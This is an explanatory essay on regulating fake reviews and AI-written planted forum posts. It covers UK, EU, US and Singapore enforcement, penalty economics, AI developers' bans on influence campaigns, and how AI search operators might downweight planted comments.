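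Britain's ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company without going to court. In March 2026, the CMA opened what TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* calls the first formal fake-review cases under the Act. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* lists five companies under investigation. The CMA is investigating whether Dignity, a funeral company, asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers discounts for five-star reviews. The cases against Autotrader, Feefo and Just Eat concern missing negative reviews or inflated star ratings.

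The CMA had expected to report on these cases in September. In October, Cochrane (2026) wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five were continuing and promised an update in the coming months. The CMA had imposed over £11.8 million in fines since April, but the cases it had settled were about pricing.

There is some evidence that the CMA's letters had an effect. The CMA checked more than 100 publishers of reviews and wrote to 54 of them, and 90% made changes. That is a good response to a letter, and these publishers knew that large fines were possible. But they were established businesses that the CMA could easily contact, and changing a company's procedures doesn't necessarily reduce the number of fake reviews.

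### Laws about machines

Most of the transparency duties in the EU AI Act depend on whether a machine made something. Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images and sound. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. There has not been time for a record of enforcement to develop.

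Professional users of AI have to label deepfakes, but they have to label text only if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. Even then, the text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A comment recommending headphones would probably not need a label. Hidden marks in AI-generated text might help Reddit detect it when it is pasted into comments, but rewriting can remove them, and honest members' AI-assisted comments would carry them too. The older directive on unfair commercial practices is much more relevant, because it forbids a firm to pose as a consumer whether or not it uses AI.

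California's law has applied since July 2019. It covers only platforms with at least 10 million American visitors a month, and only accounts run almost entirely by software, so it doesn't cover an employee who pastes a chatbot's text into Reddit. Maine passed a broader law in 2025, which requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with a machine if the consumers might otherwise be misled. Neither law seems to have produced a prominent case about planted recommendations.

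### Penalty times probability

A fine enters the headphone maker's decision in the same way as the price of an account. If q is the probability that the firm has to pay for a given post and F is the penalty for that post, planting pays when

g > c + D/N + qF

In the example with 50 firms, a post leaves its firm $4.10 ahead before any penalty, so qF must be more than $4.10 to deter it. At the American maximum of $53,088, a chance of about one in 13,000 of being penalized would be enough. But National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) notes that $53,088 is the most the FTC can seek in litigation. A smaller penalty would require a higher chance. The maximum usually rises with inflation, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget canceled the 2026 increase in its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

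TruHeight's payment gives a more realistic figure. If "several thousand" means 3,000 reviews, $750,000 comes to $250 per review. The true figure is lower, because the settlement also covered the health claims. At $250 per post, a firm would hold back only if it expected to pay for more than about one post in 61.

Small firms also can't lose more than they have. Suppose a headphone maker plants 1,000 posts a year, nets $4,100 from them, and has a one in 2,000 chance of being prosecuted. A penalty would have to exceed $8.2 million to deter it. The law allows up to $53 million for 1,000 violations, but if the company has only $500,000, its expected loss is $250, and raising the maximum fine wouldn't change that. The same law may well deter a brand like Sony, which has much more to lose.

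The real probability of being caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many firms break the law. A regulator can probably raise it fastest by going after the sellers of fake reviews, who have to advertise and who keep records of their customers.

AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes the action Singapore's competition regulator took in September 2026 against Julian Tung, who had allegedly sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including funeral companies, hair studios and restaurants. Packages cost between $139 and $219, presumably in Singapore dollars. Tung used AI to vary the style, add local details and include small imperfections. Some reviews began with doubts about the business before describing a good experience. People recruited on Telegram posted the reviews, and Tung offered to replace any that a site deleted, up to 30% of the number bought.

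Tung's online dashboard let clients track their orders, a kind of record that outsiders never see on Reddit. A single investigation led to customers that would have been very hard to find one by one. Of the 47 businesses in its first phase, 45 admitted buying reviews. They must find and remove the reviews, and publish an apology for six months on their websites, on their social media accounts and at their premises. AsiaOne mentions no fines. An apology on the door may hurt a local hair studio quite badly, but a brand that exists only as a shop listing could close and reopen under another name.

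Regulators elsewhere could start with a test purchase. Liu and colleagues paid only $14 for posts about an invented topic, then saw which accounts published them. A regulator that can demand the seller's records could then find the other customers, if the seller is within its jurisdiction.

### What AI developers can refuse

A few companies supply the most widely used models, so they might find it easier to cooperate than thousands of sellers would. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid deceptive influence campaigns, close the accounts of customers who run them, and publish reports on some of the cases.

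Several of these cases involve commercial operators. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing company that had generated articles and comments for social networks. In June 2025, it described a similar campaign by Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a professional "influence-as-a-service" operation had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake personas and decide when each should comment, like or share.

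These businesses promoted political content. OpenAI's October 2024 report described a case closer to ordinary selling, in which accounts started conversations on X and sent people links to gambling sites. The reports don't show how common each kind of campaign is, because investigators look hardest for political ones and developers choose which to publish.

Commercial planting is also harder to recognise. A request for 20 friendly paragraphs about a pair of headphones could come from someone writing a catalogue or someone about to post them under 20 names. The developer sees the request but usually not where the text goes, and customers can lie about that. The Zurich researchers falsely told the model that the Reddit users had agreed to take part in the study.

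The law puts little pressure on developers to look harder for misuse. In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr, whose AI writing service included a review generator, of giving its customers the means to deceive people. Rytr accepted an order not to offer one, but the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. The FTC's rule against fake reviews still applies to anyone who sells them, but a general writing tool can produce the same text without being sold for that purpose.

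Even if every large developer refused all such requests, firms could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without an account that a developer could close. El and Zou trained two small models of this kind to write sales pitches, and a forum comment hardly requires a more capable model. If bans forced a firm to use a more expensive model, the text of each comment would still cost only a few cents.

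Bans can make a large campaign less convenient, and developers' reports can help platforms find the accounts involved. But an agreement among developers won't hold firms back if even a few developers stay outside it, because a firm needs only one model that will do the work.

### What happened to bought links

AI search operators are in a stronger position than model developers to hold firms back. If one developer blocks a headphone maker from generating comments, the firm can switch to another model. But it can't choose which chatbots people use, and it needs those chatbots to repeat its comments.

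In the example with four headphone makers, a planted post lost its firm 50 cents until chatbots repeated it, which added $3. If the operators responsible for more than five-sixths of that $3 agreed to stop relying on forum posts, less than 50 cents would remain and planting would lose money again, even if a few small operators stayed out of the agreement. With 50 makers, planting was profitable even before chatbots repeated the posts, so the operators could make it less profitable but not end it.

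The operators also do not need a formal agreement, because each gains from giving better answers whatever the others do. Their products already differ a good deal in how often they cite user-written pages.

The bought links that Manic compares to planted Reddit posts were valuable because Google ranked pages partly by how many other sites linked to them. They often came from sites that existed only to provide links. In April 2012, Google introduced Penguin, a change to its ranking system that pushed down sites with suspicious links. Google estimated that this noticeably affected about 3% of English-language searches. Bought links could now lower a company's ranking, and many companies tried to get theirs removed.

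That is encouraging in one respect, because Google changed what the links were worth without having to catch the sellers or prove who had paid. AI search operators could similarly give less weight to new accounts, threads where one brand appears suspiciously often, or claims that no independent source supports. They would have to build this into how they choose pages, because asking models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands made them recommend more fakes in Luo and Chen's test.

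The precedent applies less well to punishment. If a chatbot demoted every brand that suspicious accounts praised, a headphone maker could get a rival demoted by planting clumsy praise for it. Site owners feared the same tactic with links, and in October 2012 Google gave them a tool to disown links they didn't want. A headphone maker has no practical way to disown praise from strangers. In 2016, Google changed Penguin so that it mostly ignored bad links instead of demoting the whole site.

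Ignoring planted comments is fairer to the brands they name, but the firm that plants them can keep trying for about 22 cents per failed comment.

A link farm also has little value to readers, while a forum thread may hold the only honest description of how a pair of headphones broke. Operators that ignore forums to avoid planted comments lose that description too. They could be more selective if Reddit told them which accounts it suspected and which posts it had deleted. Google and OpenAI already pay Reddit for its conversations, so they could ask for this information in those deals.

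Penguin didn't end the trade in links either. Spammers came to Digg in 2026 because they thought Google still gave weight to links from the site.

### The case against more regulation

Many sellers of reviews, and many of the brands that use them, are outside the countries whose shoppers they deceive, but this doesn't always protect them. Shein, a clothing retailer founded in China and based in Singapore, agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle American allegations about shipping times, the origin of its cotton and its handling of reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The money will compensate customers, and the order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews, so this wasn't a fine for planting positive ones. Shein denied liability, but unlike a seller with one product and a rented warehouse, it had a large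 American business to protect.

Stricter laws can also burden honest people. Under the FTC's guidance, a small business owner can ask relatives for reviews if they clearly disclose the relationship, which seems a modest demand. Duties on sites are harder to get right. If a volunteer who runs a small headphone forum could be fined for missing a planted comment, the safest response would be to delete anything doubtful, including a newcomer's complaint about a broken pair. The American rule avoids this by exempting hosts, but the exemption also covers Reddit. Britain requires reasonable and proportionate steps, which gives a small forum some protection but leaves its owner to guess what a regulator will consider reasonable. The law firm RPC, in *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026), advises businesses to check every aspect of their review systems,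 which is easier for a company with lawyers.

Regulation can also protect honest speakers. The FTC's rule forbids using groundless legal threats to prevent or remove a review, such as one from a customer whose product broke.

A more basic weakness of mandatory labels for AI-written posts is that the firms that plant posts are the least likely to apply them. Suppose a forum has 100 comments, of which honest members wrote 60 unaided and 30 with a chatbot's help, and firms planted the other 10. If the law requires labels on AI text and only the honest members comply, the planted share of unlabelled comments rises from 10% to 14% (10 of 70). As with Reddit's labels for bots, a missing label could make the planted comments more convincing.
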